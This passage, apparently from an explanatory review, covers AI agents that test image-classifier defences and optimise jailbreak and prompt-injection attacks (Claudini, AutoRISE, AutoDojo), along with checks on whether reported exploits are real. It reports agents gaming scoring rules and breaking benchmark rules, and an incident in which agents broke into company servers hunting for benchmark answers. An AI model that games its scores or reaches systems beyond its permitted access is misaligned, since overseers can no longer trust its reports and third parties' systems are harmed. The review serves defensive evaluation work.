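Half of the 40 failures came before the agent had attacked anything. Many defences process the image with ordinary Python code, which the agent had trouble converting into a form it could use for an attack. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for TensorFlow 1, an old version of the library, because they kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. The researchers themselves couldn't run most of the public code they had collected from 211 papers, despite spending a few hours on each.

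The agent's later failures were due to a lack of expertise. Some defences contained a step with no useful gradient, and in one case the agent replaced the gradient with the sum of the image's pixels, which is meaningless. When a gradient existed but pointed in the wrong direction, the agent never found the remedy. Both problems are forms of gradient masking, which human specialists know how to get around.

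If the road-sign engineer's model is an ordinary PyTorch network, it is probably easier to attack than these defences, because an agent should have little trouble loading it or computing a gradient. But an agent can break a defence in this benchmark without measuring its robustness accurately, because a defence counts as broken once its robust accuracy falls below half of its ordinary accuracy. If a model classifies 90% of images correctly without an attack, an agent succeeds by lowering that to 44%, even if a specialist could lower it to 5%. An engineer who reported the 44% to a customer would badly overstate the model's robustness.

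All of these scores come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and there seems to be no published score for a 2026 model. Such results can go out of date quickly, as tests on ordinary software show. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tested models on 41 known software flaws. All the models could trigger flaws, but only models since Claude Opus 4.6 made any progress on a harder stage of turning a flaw into a working attack. Current agents may well get past the steps that stopped Sonnet 3.7.

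### Agents that improve attacks

Agents can also improve the attacks themselves. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave agents more than 30 published white-box attacks on language models, along with their results and a program that scored new versions. Each agent proposed a change, wrote the code, read the score and tried again, usually about 100 times.

| Target | Best existing attack | Best attack from an agent |
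|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a filter for harmful requests | 48% | 80% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection | 82% | 100% |

The 80% is probably a little too high. The researchers tested the agent on 40 requests it hadn't seen, but they also used those 40 to pick its best version. A second, independent run reached 75%, so the improvement is real. In the prompt injection test, the attack only had to make the model print a particular word instead of following its instructions, which is much easier than getting an agent to leak a customer's data.

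Most of the progress came from combining known attacks and adjusting their settings. Without the library of earlier attacks, Claude Opus 4.6 did far worse, even though it could still search the internet. A well-maintained toolbox may therefore remain valuable even if people stop using it directly, because agents can build on its attacks.

The agents cheated here too. After one ran out of real improvements, it broke the rule on the length of the attack text and searched for lucky random starting points. This improved its score on the training example but not on new ones. GPT-5.5 found a shortcut that met the scoring rule without producing a better attack, and the researchers had to tell it to stop. The researchers spotted these tricks easily because they had kept separate test examples and knew what a legitimate improvement looked like. An engineer without that knowledge might have reported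 the improved training score as progress.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. *Claudini* partly overturns this, because its agent tailored an attack to a specific safety filter. The agent's attack on Meta-SecAlign, however, was a general one that it had developed on unrelated models. *Claudini* argues that every new defence should at least have to withstand this kind of automated attack. That is a reasonable minimum, but a defence that survives could still fail against a specialist or a later agent.

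Other groups have built similar systems. In *AutoRISE* (2026), a coding agent rewrites a program that generates jailbreaks and keeps each change that raises the program's score. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) applies this kind of search to agents in commercial use. *AutoDojo* (2026) uses an automated attacker to test ten defences against prompt injection on five models, and finds that tests with fixed prompts often overstate how well a defence works. The score in *AutoRISE* comes partly from language models acting as judges. An agent optimising such a score may learn to fool the judges instead of the target, so a person still has to read some of the answers.

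### Checking whether a success is real

A program can report a successful attack that never happened. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (Chen, 2026) audited artifacts from 18 papers in which language models and agents reproduce, exploit or repair flaws in ordinary software. Ten papers' artifacts completed their stated task as supplied, and one more did so after a small repair.

Chen then ran all 102 cases from one benchmark, each of which contains a script that is supposed to reproduce a known flaw. In the main experiment, 34 of 87 runs produced some sign of success, such as a crash or a message. Chen used two control experiments to check such signs:

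| Control | Cases with a clear result | Sign of success still appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Run the script on a version in which the flaw is supposed to be fixed | 30 | 20 |
| Give the vulnerable program harmless input | 16 | 7 |

Only two cases passed both controls and showed the behaviour expected from the flaw, though Chen hadn't finished every check on the others. One script was supposed to attack OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic, with a malformed message, but instead it called a function with an empty value, which crashes any version of the library. The code includes a comment that this is to "simulate vulnerability". Some scripts also reported failure when the attack had worked. One did so because it was looking for a file that the attack never created.

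The figure of 20 out of 30 may be too high, because some of the "fixed" versions ran on old operating systems that no longer receive updates and so may still have contained the flaw. The cases also come from a single benchmark. But the OpenSSL script would be wrong under any method of counting, and checking only that it ran and reported success would not have revealed the error.

Among tests of machine-learning models, this applies most directly to scanners for language models, whose judges also raise false alarms. The engineer can copy Chen's harmless-input control by giving the judge ordinary conversations with the company's chatbot and counting how many it marks as failures.

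A successful evasion attack is easier to verify, because the altered image is itself the evidence. A short program that the agent can't edit is enough:

```
for each original image x, its label y, and the agent's version x_adv:
    valid  = (every pixel of x_adv is within 8/255 of x)
             AND (every pixel is between 0 and 1)
    broken = valid AND (class of original_model(x_adv)) != y
```

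The engineer should use the original model, in case the agent changed its own copy. This program would expose an agent that had exceeded the budget or made up its results. If the agent breaks very few images, its attack may be faulty, which this program can't detect. To check for this, the engineer can have the agent attack an undefended model, where the attack should succeed on almost every image. A harder test is to have it attack a defence with a known fault, such as one from Google's course, to see whether it notices a misleading gradient. The agent may have seen published solutions to the course, so a modified version would be a better test.

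Researchers have hardly tested whether agents can judge if a correct result matters for the real system. The closest evidence comes from a component of Heye and colleagues' toolkit that looks for ten common flaws in security papers, including unrealistic threat models and tests done only in a laboratory. It detected seven of the flaws with at least 90% accuracy but did about as well as guessing on an eighth. The dataset had only 30 papers, too few to test the other two. Recognising an unrealistic threat model in a paper is also easier than writing a realistic one for a road sign, which requires knowing where the cars drive and who might want to interfere with them.

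### More tests and more attackers

Agents make testing much cheaper for engineers without specialist training. In the earlier version of *AutoAdvExBench*, an attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74. At that price, the road-sign engineer could have an agent write the wrapper, try several attacks and repeat the test for every new version of the classifier. Many of the practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed lacked both the time and the knowledge to do this themselves.

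None of these studies gave an agent to an untrained engineer and checked whether the resulting test was valid. Wu and colleagues came closest with a small user study of ArtifactCopilot's reports, but all eight participants had at least three years of research experience. They reached the same decision as the agent in 15 of the 16 reviews for which they had a report. The reports may have been right, but the participants may also have deferred to them, and a beginner would be even more likely to do so.

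An engineer also has to limit what the agent can reach. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents, running with reduced safeguards, broke into servers belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a benchmark. They used previously unknown flaws to get around network restrictions. An agent that tests a road-sign model needs the model and some images, but it doesn't need the company's passwords or unrestricted internet access.

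Attackers benefit from the same abilities. In *ExploitGym* (2026), which tests whether agents can turn software flaws into working attacks, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120 within a two-hour limit. The usual protections were off, and turning them on substantially reduced the success rates but did not eliminate the attacks. The tasks involve ordinary software, but an attacker who breaks into a company's server may not need an adversarial example.

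Model developers try to stop their models from helping with attacks, with very uneven results. According to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), testers in July 2026 found no general way round the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000. Finding one for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. An attacker can choose the weakest model, so strong safeguards on the others give limited protection.

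*Claudini* publishes all its attacks and predicts little serious misuse, because the attacks need access to the target's gradients. This requirement protects models that companies keep on their own servers, but not the two models in the table, which anyone can download. An agent that can install and adapt the code also lets the least skilled attackers use it, and Shevlane and Dafoe had not expected published code to help such attackers.

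An unreliable agent is also more useful to an attacker than to a tester. If it fails nine times and succeeds once, the attacker can use the success, while the tester has to work out whether each failure means the model resisted the attack or the agent carried it out badly. The road-sign engineer does have the advantage of full access to the model and can retrain it before release. But once the classifier is in cars, an attacker can use newer agents than the engineer tested with, so the engineer would need to repeat the test as agents improve and have a way to update the cars.
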